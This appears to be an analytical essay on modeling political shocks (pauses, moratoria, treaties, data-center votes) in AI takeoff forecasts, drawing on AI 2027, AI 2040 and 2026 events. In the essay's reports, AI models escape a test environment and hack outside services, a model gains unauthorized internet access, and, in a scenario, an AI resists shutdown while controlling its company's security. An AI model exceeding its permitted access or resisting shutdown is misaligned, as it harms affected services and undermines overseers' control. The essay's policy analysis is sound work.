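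The slowdown is also brief. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but agree on nothing. Two months later, the President chooses to try to defeat China rather than make a deal. The two countries agree to a treaty only in July 2028, when both have superhuman AI and their AIs have negotiated the terms.

### Which numbers come from forecasts

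Kokotajlo and colleagues published supplements on timelines, takeoff, compute, security and AI goals. The timelines supplement extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. Its forecast puts 2027 among the most likely years for AI to take over coding, but the scenario's choice of March is a single point from a wide distribution.

The takeoff supplement, which supports the dates in the race ending, estimates how long each later step would take if only humans worked on software, then shortens that time to allow for help from AI. The authors think it plausible that the progress they describe for 2027 would happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. That uncertainty is much larger than the four months between the two endings.

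| Number in the scenario | Main basis |
|---|---|
| AI takes over coding in March 2027 | Timelines forecast |
| ASI arrives in December 2027 in the race ending | Takeoff forecast |
| OpenBrain has 20% of world compute | Compute forecast |
| OpenBrain's share rises to 50% | Compute forecast, plus a judgment about what the government would do |
| Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 | Apparently judgment, because the takeoff forecast assumes uninterrupted progress |
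| The leak happens in October and the vote is 6–4 | Judgment |
| 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem | Judgment |

The political events in AI 2027 are based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments and companies, and on feedback from more than 100 people. Such exercises can reveal decisions that a writer working alone would miss, but they don't show how often a real committee would vote to slow down.

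Changing a forecast's dates can also disrupt its political events. In July 2025, AI 2027's median date for AI that takes over coding moved a year and a half later. The same delay would move the committee's vote from October 2027 to April 2029, after the presidential election that occupies much of the slowdown ending. A different president might then be in office.

### How likely the authors consider each ending

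Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, so it represents their view of the most plausible course of events. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same branch point.

AI 2027 favors the Oversight Committee's decision to slow down, but it doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. It also describes the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment as optimistic. In that ending, the committee controls the superintelligent AI, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, summarize the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

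The scenario doesn't assign a probability to either ending. A 6–4 vote suggests that the decision was close, but it doesn't mean that a slowdown has a 60% chance. Averaging the two dates for ASI wouldn't give a sensible forecast either, because the average would give each decision a 50% chance and depend on the leak, the backlash and the committee all coming about as described.

### A challenge from a different branch

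*AI 2027* invited critics to write their own continuations, starting wherever they think the story first goes wrong, and offered prizes for the best ones. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) is one such alternative. It changes an assumption about the American AI industry that makes the committee's vote unusually powerful in *AI 2027*.

In the alternative, two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain. If only OpenBrain slowed down, one of them could take the lead after a month, so the vote would delay the first ASI by only about that long. To gain more time, the government would have to restrain all three companies. In *AI 2027*, the gap is larger, so the President has time to deal with the competitors after the vote.

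The alternative to the original slowdown ending also explores what happens if Agent-4 resists shutdown. A committee's decision changes research speed only if the company can carry it out, and in the original story Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. A modeler who represents a political decision as an immediate drop in research speed assumes that the company can carry it out, as the original slowdown ending does.

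Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that many parts of the story could go differently, and say they explored many other branches and aren't attached to this one. They defend including so much detail by saying that writing out specific events forced them to think through problems they could have overlooked in an abstract argument. The alternative scenario supports this defense, since its author could identify exactly which assumptions to change.

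### An agreement before domestic rules

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a recommendation, although the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States makes only good choices in the scenario by "narrative fiat", while other countries act in their own interest and try to thwart it when that benefits them. The scenario therefore assumes American support for the plan but has to explain why China would agree. Its explanation is that China would share American fears about AI and, because it would be losing the race, would improve its position by accepting an enforced tie.

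The turning point comes in the late 2020s, when several alarming advances convince the American government that it is losing control of AI. The President proposes an agreement, and the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They locate existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of the existing chips.

Companies then train more capable AI under a limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, AI progress pauses at the level of the most brilliant humans, and these systems spend several years on alignment research. In 2040, humans give fully aligned AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

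Unlike a delay from a compute cap, the ten-year delay from 2030 to 2040 does not come from a takeoff model. Alexander explains that superintelligence arrives so soon after the transfer of control only for the sake of the story. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if AI systems advised doing so to be sure that it was safe.

The authors do have reasons for planning on one or two decades. Arms control agreements often collapse, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss could support a secret project, which the authors think would need more than a decade to become decisive. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI could also become possible on computers too small to monitor.

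In the scenario, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that in reality it might be good to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later. By December, Lifland wanted an American pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating.

The order in which the two countries slow down affects the American lead. If both slow down together, the lead can stay roughly the same. If the United States slows down first, its lead will probably shrink during the negotiations, which weakens one of China's reasons for accepting a tie. An American pause could still help if it made the offer more credible, or if China depended so heavily on copying that it slowed down too. A simulation of domestic rules followed by an agreement would therefore need to model the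 two countries separately.

### The other routes in AI 2040

Readers can also leave Plan A for shorter scenarios, which Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists as Plans B, C, D and S. Plan B, Lifland's fallback if China refuses to cooperate, includes efforts to slow China down. Plan S would delay superintelligence much longer than Plan A would, perhaps for more than 25 years.

The choice between plans is less informative than the choice in AI 2027. One of the scenario's writers explains in comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that the shorter routes are less detailed and end ambiguously. Plan A has more than a dozen supplements on how it would work. This extra detail could make Plan A seem more feasible than the others, even though the project acknowledges in the same discussion that Plan S might be better.

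The list also leaves out options that other people consider promising. One commenter prefers to restrict compute severely and let algorithms improve slowly, and estimates that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wants governments to punish researchers who share discoveries about AI. The reply to this was that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but might be worth considering with enough political support.

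Alexander admits that readers could doubt whether any government would have the political will for such an ambitious plan. In the scenario, the political will comes from trustworthy AI forecasters that show voters and politicians which policies work. Those forecasters appear only in the scenario, so they can't be evidence that the United States would sign the agreement. The plan is more useful for testing whether the agreement could survive once both countries had signed it.

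### Futures without British policy

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures in which the British government adopts no new policy. Officials can test a proposed policy against each one. If the scenarios already included a British response, officials would risk counting its effects twice.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Effect on jobs | Other features |
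|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI replaces workers in certain sectors and roles | Security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | AI replaces a considerable number of workers | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Labor markets adapt | International standards keep most systems secure |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces workers on a large scale | Most profits go overseas |
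| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | AI replaces workers on a large scale | Misaligned AI poses severe risks |

For example, officials could ask whether a retraining program designed for Slow Burn would be large enough for the Transformation Economy, or whether a tax on AI profits would still raise money if most went to foreign companies. A policy that works reasonably well in all five futures may be a better choice than one that works very well in only one.

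In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues keep the technology the same up to the vote and vary the political decision, whereas the Government Office for Science varies the technology and its effects and leaves the decision to the reader. CFG, a European think tank, also offers a range of futures for testing policies in *Advanced AI possible futures*.

The British scenarios still include politics, since global cooperation is one of the six uncertainties used to construct them, along with capability, access to models, security, adoption and the effect on jobs. Augmented Growth depends on governments agreeing on international standards, and in Take-Off, competition leads developers to neglect safety. These assumptions are harder to notice than the vote in AI 2027 because the reader never sees anyone making these choices.

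The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another. Treating Take-Off as a forecast would also mean assuming that the British government does nothing about severe AI risks for the rest of the decade.

### When there is no single decision

The political response to AI in 2026 looked more like a series of small steps than a single vote. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The AI Futures Project responded with four regulatory options and suggested introducing them roughly in order from simplest to most difficult. Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period and postponed its next large training run.

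Some of these steps have very little effect on their own. Lifland reports that postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A scenario with one choice between racing and slowing down cannot easily represent a measure this small, or a series of small measures that together cause a substantial delay.

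Scenario writers could add more branch points, but the number of stories would grow quickly. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 combinations. The British researchers had this problem in 2023, when they combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties. They eliminated the combinations that seemed implausible or inconsistent, then asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13.

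A takeoff simulation could run all 32 combinations, including those in which a government introduces a restriction and later repeals it. The modeler would need to give each decision a start date, size and duration, and specify how it affects the next one. In AI 2027, for instance, the President can take over the competitors' compute partly because the leak has already frightened the public and the government.

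## Setting the size, date and probability of a political shock

*AI 2027* relies on judgment for when the memo leaks and how the committee votes. A modeler who adds a pause to a takeoff simulation must likewise choose its size, date and probability, but by the end of 2026 there were some real events to start from. That year, AI companies, the White House, a state governor and local voters interrupted AI development or the construction of data centers.

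### Interruptions since June 2026

In the table, pretraining refers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

| Interruption | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
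| Shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A jailbreak of Fable | White House | Access to both models | Other companies' models | 19 days |
| Government access before release, from June | Cyber capabilities of new models | President | Release, if the company takes part | Training and internal use | Up to 30 days |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, summer | Informal government review | OpenAI, under government pressure | General release | Use by approved organizations | Two weeks |
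| New York moratorium, July | Strain on the grid and the environment | Governor | New data centers above 50 megawatts | Smaller data centers | Up to a year |
| OpenAI's first pause, announced in August | Hacking by its models; a new model's cyber capabilities | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models for release | Work on security and monitoring | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A model's unauthorized internet access | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its best models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days |
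| Anthropic's training delay, from November | No incident; higher safety standards | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Other research | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's release pause, autumn | Concern that safeguards were falling behind | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until safeguards improve |

The June shutdown came with almost no warning. According to *AI #173*, the White House imposed export controls on the two models at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday. Amazon had told officials about the jailbreak, and Amodei had tried to explain to them why he saw no need to shut the model down. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that universities, hospitals and banks depend on such models, and that the government had published neither its criteria nor a way to get the models reinstated.

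The 30-day limit on government access comes from Executive Order 14409, which makes participation voluntary. The order doesn't define when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, President Trump canceled the signing because he worried the order would be too burdensome, then signed the shorter version the following Tuesday. A modeler who had used the draft's limit would have made the shock three times too long. thezvi also expects companies to take part whether they want to or not, so a rule's legal status can be a poor predictor of its effect.

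Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Around the same time, the company found signs that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning (RL) training on the latest models intended for release, and that the company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

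The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause also covered internal use of its frontier models.

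Anthropic's delay is the only case in the table of a company slowing its training without an incident. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic has promised a longer delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei called its launch setbacks "costly delays".

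### Shorter and narrower than simulated shocks

Five interruptions at companies had ended by December 2026, and their median length was two weeks. The longest was Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos model. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that the company had held the model back from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. The other four were the June shutdown, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's two pauses.

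A twelve-month pause in a simulation is 26 times as long as a typical two-week interruption in 2026. In Gan's takeoff model, stopping all capabilities research for two weeks at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by about five days. A twelve-month pause delays it by 5.2 months, which is about 32 times as much.

The real pauses also did not stop all capabilities research, and each affected only one company. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That is true for Anthropic's position in the race, but Lifland estimates that the effect on progress is only two to three days. Nothing in 2026 resembled a global cap on compute or a treaty that removed 90% of a company's chips.

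However, short pauses can come close together. Between the July incident and October 1, OpenAI's two pauses stopped some of its most advanced RL training for 25 days, roughly a third of the time. A modeler who expects pauses to stay this frequent could reduce the company's yearly RL training instead of adding a single pause.

A pause can also leave behind controls that cost more time than the pause itself. OpenAI now monitors RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. If the same overhead applied to all research compute, the company would get a sixth less research from its chips. With total compute tripling every year, the formula for the maximum delay from a share limit gives

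$$\frac{\ln 1.2}{\ln 3} = 0.17 \text{ years}$$

or two months. The true figure should be lower because the monitoring covers only some of the company's compute, but it could still exceed the delay from the two-week pause.

New York's moratorium is the only entry in the table about as long as a simulated pause. The state has barred construction of large data centers for up to a year while it writes new rules, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). But companies can still build in other states. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that data centers and other large electricity users in New York were requesting more than 12 gigawatts from the grid. Counting all 12 gigawatts as lost AI compute would exaggerate the shock, since some of the projects aren't data centers and some of the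 data centers would have opened later anyway or could move elsewhere.

### Choosing a date

Most of the interruptions at AI companies followed a discovery about a particular model, such as a jailbreak or an escape. Nobody could have predicted those dates a year earlier. A modeler can draw the date at random in each run or make the shock depend on capability, rather than fixing the date in advance.

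Elections and legislative sessions are easier to date. Ten states voted on data centers on November 3, and Virginia's legislature will consider new restrictions in 2027. Any slowdown in compute growth would come later than the vote, because a moratorium mainly affects buildings that companies haven't started. A modeler should therefore lower the compute curve from the time when those buildings would have opened.

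The public may also learn of a pause long after it begins or ends. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. Anthropic's delay made headlines on November 30, but Tech Trenches found a mention of a delay of "more than a month" in the stock market listing document that the company had filed on October 26. A simulation that dated this shock from the headlines would start it at least five weeks after the decision. Outsiders have no independent record of the original schedule, so they must rely on Anthropic's account of how long the delay was.

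### From public opinion to law

An August survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75% of Americans oppose data center development in their communities, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A CBS News and YouGov poll found that opponents of a new local data center outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*.

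Such a poll is weak evidence of whether people want AI to slow down. Someone can oppose a data center because of its effect on electricity bills and still hope that AI will cure diseases soon, while someone else may fear superintelligence but not mind a data center on the edge of town. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but that result doesn't separate the two issues.

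Support for a policy is also different from the probability that it becomes law, which depends heavily on who decides. When voters decided directly on November 3, 40 of 41 local measures ended in favor of new limits or requirements, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State governments have been much more cautious. Fourteen legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centers by July, but none of the bills had produced a statewide moratorium. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium but the governor vetoed it, and New York's came from an executive order.

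Later decisions were similar. Virginia's governor announced stricter rules in September, but not the moratorium that some lawmakers wanted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom* (2026). California enacted seven laws on matters such as reporting, water and electricity costs, but none of them bans data centers.

The local results don't show how a national vote would go either. Citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of the measures, so the votes probably took place where opposition was already organized. But technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group that Capital B cites, and still lost nearly everywhere.

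Reports of the votes also differ on how strict the measures were. Capital B describes all but one as a ban or a halt to planned facilities. The National Law Review explains that many apply only to data centers above a set size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects with existing approvals. One Kansas measure lasts ten years but covers only facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A modeler who entered 40 permanent bans would greatly overstate the loss of compute.

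To estimate the probability of a national restriction, a modeler can break the process into steps:

$$P(\text{shock}) = P(\text{vote}) \times P(\text{passes} \mid \text{vote}) \times P(\text{signed} \mid \text{passes}) \times P(\text{slows AI} \mid \text{signed})$$

Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 80%, 30%, 50% and 50% gives 6%. A poll mainly affects the first two. The third depends on the president. Trump wants the United States to be the world's "AI capital", but his administration shut down two of the country's most advanced models within a few days of signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. A modeler should therefore estimate the chance of sudden executive action separately from the chance of a law.

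Support from AI companies raises the probability of modest limits more than that of a long pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress. But in the November sequel, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

### How little the record says about long pauses

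The five completed interruptions show that short ones are common, but they are a weak basis for estimating the chance of a year-long pause because none lasted that long.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from few observations. It treats every probability as equally likely at first. If $k$ out of $n$ past cases had some feature, the chance that the next one has it is

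$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

None of the five cases was a year-long pause, so the chance that the next interruption lasts a year is 1/7, or 14%. The five cases happened within about eight months. If eight more happen over the following year, the same method gives a 57% chance that at least one lasts a year, which seems much too high.

The calculation goes wrong because it starts by treating every probability as equally likely. With no observations, the method would give 89%, so most of the 57% comes from that assumption. The cases also differ from a long pause. Most ended when a company fixed a security problem or finished a review, whereas a year-long pause would probably need a law, a treaty or a much worse incident.

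A modeler could start from a lower probability, but the answer would again depend mostly on that choice. It is more honest to run the simulation with several probabilities, such as 5%, 15% and 30%, and report how the dates change. Short company pauses, however, were so common in 2026 that a simulation of 2027 should probably include some in every run.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many forecasts of AI milestones leave politics out on purpose. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, for example, is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so it can be correct even if a pause moves the real date to 2030.

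To get an overall forecast, a modeler combines it with a second forecast for the case of a slowdown:

$$P(\text{milestone by } t) = (1-p)\,F_0(t) + p\,F_1(t)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a slowdown, $F_0(t)$ is the probability of reaching the milestone by date $t$ without one, and $F_1(t)$ is the probability with one.

Suppose that without a slowdown, a milestone falls in 2029, 2031 or 2034 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The mean date is 2031.3 and the median is 2031. A 30% chance of a two-year delay, independent of the original date, moves 9 percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2031, 12 from 2031 to 2033, and 9 from 2034 to 2036. The probability of 2029 therefore falls from 30% to 21%.

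The mean rises by $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ years, to 2031.9. The median stays at 2031, because the chance of reaching the milestone by then is still 58%, down from 70%. Reporting only the median would hide the effect of the possible slowdown.

The median moves to 2033 only if the chance of the delay exceeds 50%. If the delay lasted five years instead of two, a 30% chance would move the median to 2034. The median jumps like this because the example has only three original dates. A forecast spread over many dates would shift more smoothly, although its median could still move less than its mean.

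Independence is a strong assumption. The next table keeps the two-year delay and compares several ways its probability could depend on the original date. The yearly-chance calculation places each milestone at the start of its year.

| When the delay happens | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 40% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% chance, whatever the original date | 21% | 37% | 12% | 21% | 9% |
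| 8% chance each year from 2027 until the milestone | 25% | 33% | 11% | 17% | 13% |
| Only if the milestone would fall in 2029 | 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Only if the milestone would fall in 2034 | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

In every row with a delay, the mean moves by about 0.6 years and the median stays at 2031, but the chance of reaching the milestone in 2029 ranges from zero to 30%. That chance is probably the most important number in the table for someone worried about very early superintelligence. The delay prevents early arrival if fast progress frightens governments into acting, but it mostly postpones milestones that were already late if slow progress simply gives governments more time to pass a law.

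The modeler also has to check that the original forecast doesn't already account for regulation. Even the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown condition is hard to apply literally, because Anthropic has already slowed itself by postponing pretraining and adopting a 14-day waiting period. The forecast is best read as excluding only slowdowns large enough to move its dates noticeably, so $p$ should cover only those.

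A trend fitted to data from the second half of 2026 already includes the time that OpenAI and Anthropic lost to short pauses. If a modeler extends that trend and then subtracts time for similar pauses, the simulated companies will progress too slowly. Only pauses longer or more frequent than those of 2026 should count as an additional shock.

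## What is lost when politics does not react to capability

Suppose an AI company reaches AC two years earlier than anyone expected. In a simulation with an imposed pause, the pause is as long and strict as it would be if AI had improved slowly. In reality, faster progress could frighten the public, make governments more determined to win, or make a rule harder to enforce. Takeoff simulations leave out these reactions, some of which would slow AI down and others speed it up.

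### From capability to public reaction

More capable AI can cause accidents or replace workers, which alarms the public and leads politicians to act. Some direct evidence links capability to accidents, since most interruptions at AI companies in 2026 followed a discovery about what a particular model could do.

The evidence on jobs is more about fear than actual losses. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government. One truck driver, who still had his job, was most concerned that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. A model in which only unemployment causes a backlash might therefore start it too late.

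The same poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. That is a small increase, given that AI models hacked several outside organizations during those ten months. Since 60% already wanted more regulation in 2025, general support alone can't explain why so many restrictions came in 2026.

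How much voters care about AI may explain more, but it is hard to measure. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win, which fits the earlier poll in which more than half of midterm voters called the issue a major or crucial factor. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal. Cygnal also found that voters ranked AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as targets for a crackdown, so people can want strict rules for AI without choosing a candidate because of them. If a modeler made policy depend on how much voters care, the earlier poll would produce a strong reaction and Cygnal's 1% figure almost none.

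Election results are also hard to interpret. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records that favored rapid AI adoption. But Republicans in Congress support data centers much more than Democrats do, so a swing against the party over the cost of living would have removed many of the same people. A better test would compare the losing Republicans' records on AI with those of Republicans who kept equally competitive seats.

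The political reaction could eventually be much larger than anything in 2026. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI affects people's lives more directly, and points to the roughly $6 trillion in today's money that the Allies spent on World War II. If so, public pressure might rise slowly for years and then very quickly, and a trend fitted to the slow years would not predict the fast rise.

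### Rivalry and state support

More powerful AI also gives governments more reason to fear that a rival will build it first. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His administration issued executive orders in July 2025 to speed up data center construction, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. The public seems less concerned about China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly less than half of adults considered competing with it highly important. The same advance in AI could therefore lead a president to support the industry and voters to oppose it.

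Rivalry can also lead to conflict. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if other countries see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action. The United States could try to reduce that risk by showing it would not use AI to threaten their survival. In a simulation, an attack on data centers would be a sudden cut in compute and would be more likely in runs where one country was far ahead.

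Carlsmith gives an example of how much each government's policy depends on what it expects the other to do. A country believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds ASI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. If the rival holds back, the country may prefer to do the same, because racing would add 40 percentage points of risk. A race and mutual restraint are both stable, so the same level of capability could lead to either. A model would need to represent each government's expectations to distinguish between these outcomes.

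### Reactions to rules that don't exist yet

Companies and investors respond to rules they expect. The day after the November elections, shares in the data center companies CoreWeave and Iren fell about 9% and 11%, although Congress had passed no new restrictions. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoria that could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity.

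These falls reflect more than fear of federal regulation. Voters had just approved dozens of local restrictions, and a group of AI shares tracked by Goldman Sachs had already lost 15% in October. But lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new data centers, so even the expectation of a rule can slow construction.

Expectations of a restriction matter even when it never arrives. If a modeler imposes a moratorium in 30% of runs, the other 70% proceed as if nobody had ever considered one. Investors in those runs would have worried about a moratorium too, so the simulated progress there is probably too fast.

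### Restrictions that weaken their own support

A restriction that works prevents the kind of incident that made people want it. Similarly, when a vaccine makes a disease rare, parents may worry more about side effects than about the disease. If a pause prevented AI accidents, voters would still notice its drawbacks, such as slower progress in medicine, and might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

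This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in AI, because no major restriction has lasted long enough. New York's moratorium on large data centers, for example, began only in July 2026. Support could also outlast the original fear, because a new regulator would employ inspectors and pay auditors, who would have their own reasons to defend the rule.

A restriction that fails could lose support even faster. Carlsmith warns that poorly designed or executed restraint could cause backlash or polarization without making AI safer. He also points out that countries may leave an agreement when their leaders change.

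### The same average delay with different risks

The strongest of these reactions determines whether restrictions come mainly when AI is improving quickly or when it is improving slowly. The three-date example (2029, 2031 or 2034, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%) shows why that matters. In each row with a delay, 30% of runs take two years longer.

| Runs that the delay affects | Chance of 2029 | Chance of 2036 | Mean date | Standard deviation |
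|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 2031.3 | 2.0 years |
| Only those that would reach the milestone in 2029 | 0% | 0% | 2031.9 | 1.4 years |
| A random 30% | 21% | 9% | 2031.9 | 2.2 years |
| Only those that would reach the milestone in 2034 | 30% | 30% | 2031.9 | 2.8 years |

The same average delay of 0.6 years can therefore eliminate a 2029 arrival or leave its probability unchanged. Unlike the average, the spread of dates depends on the connection between speed and policy. If $T$ is the original date and $D$ is the delay, then

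$$\text{Var}(T+D) = \text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(D) + 2\,\text{Cov}(T,D)$$

The last term is negative if delays mostly affect early dates, which brings the dates closer together, and positive if they mostly affect late dates.

The chance of a 2029 arrival depends on the probability of a delay in the fast runs:

$$P(\text{2029 with policy}) = P(\text{2029 without policy}) \times \big[1 - P(\text{delay} \mid \text{fast run})\big]$$

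An overall delay probability of 30% is compatible with any probability from 0 to 100% in the fast runs. If rapid progress frightens governments enough to raise the probability in those runs to 60%, the chance of a 2029 arrival is 12%, and the probability of a delay in the other runs must be about 17% to keep the overall figure at 30%. Rivalry would lower the probability in the fast runs, and so would slow legislatures, because a milestone in 2029 leaves them little time to act.

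### A reaction that only speeds AI up

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does contain one social reaction to capability. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by value, the world "wakes up" to its potential and investment accelerates. The report published by Open Philanthropy gives these growth rates:

| Input to research | Yearly growth before 6% | Yearly growth after 6% |
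|---|---|---|
| Human labor and physical capital in chip research | about 4% | about 17% |
| Human labor in software research | about 20% | about 25% |

Each year, AI companies also roughly triple the share of the world's AI compute that goes to the largest training run, until that share reaches a cap.

The model has no matching threshold that triggers resistance. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists components for production, research, investment, automation, population and the largest training run, but none for public opinion or government. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, which implies around $3 trillion for automating 6%. Investors might see that money as revenue, while the people who now do the work might see it as lost pay. The model has no unemployment for them to protest against, because it assumes workers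 move immediately to tasks AI can't do.

Davidson's takeoff begins when AI reaches 20%, after it has passed 6%, so the faster investment applies to the whole takeoff. A simple calculation in his report, which assumes no help from AI, shows part of the effect. Effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold. Concentrating chips on the largest training run provides a factor of ten, and the remaining thousandfold increase takes about eight years at about 2.5-fold growth a year. Without the concentration, the full increase would take ten years at the same growth rate. A backlash that stopped companies from concentrating their chips but left research budgets alone would therefore add about two years in this calculation.

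The extra money for chip research takes effect more slowly because progress in the model depends on total past spending. Even after yearly spending starts to grow at 17%, that total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%.

Davidson based his growth rates partly on wartime munitions production and on American defense and space research after World War II. He used these cases to judge how fast an industry can grow when demand suddenly rises, without predicting a government program for AI. But governments created that demand, so his investment surge may already include something like state support. If political resistance to AI is also likely, leaving it out makes the predicted takeoff too fast.

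### The Lucas critique

A modeler could try to fix this by measuring how governments responded to AI in the past and adding the result to the model as an equation. But the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt to a new policy, so a relationship estimated under the old one may no longer hold.

His criticism applied, for example, to the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But the relationship depended partly on workers not expecting the inflation. Once they learned to expect it, they asked for higher wages, and companies no longer had the same reason to hire.

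The elasticity $z$, which measures how much research depends on compute, could change in a similar way. Its value comes from researchers whose companies buy more chips every year. Under a permanent cap, those companies would have a strong reason to shift their research to smaller experiments, which could make a shortage less harmful. If $z$ fell from 0.55 to 0.4, the slowdown from a tenfold compute cut would fall from a factor of 6 to 5, using the slowdown formula with $b = 1$.

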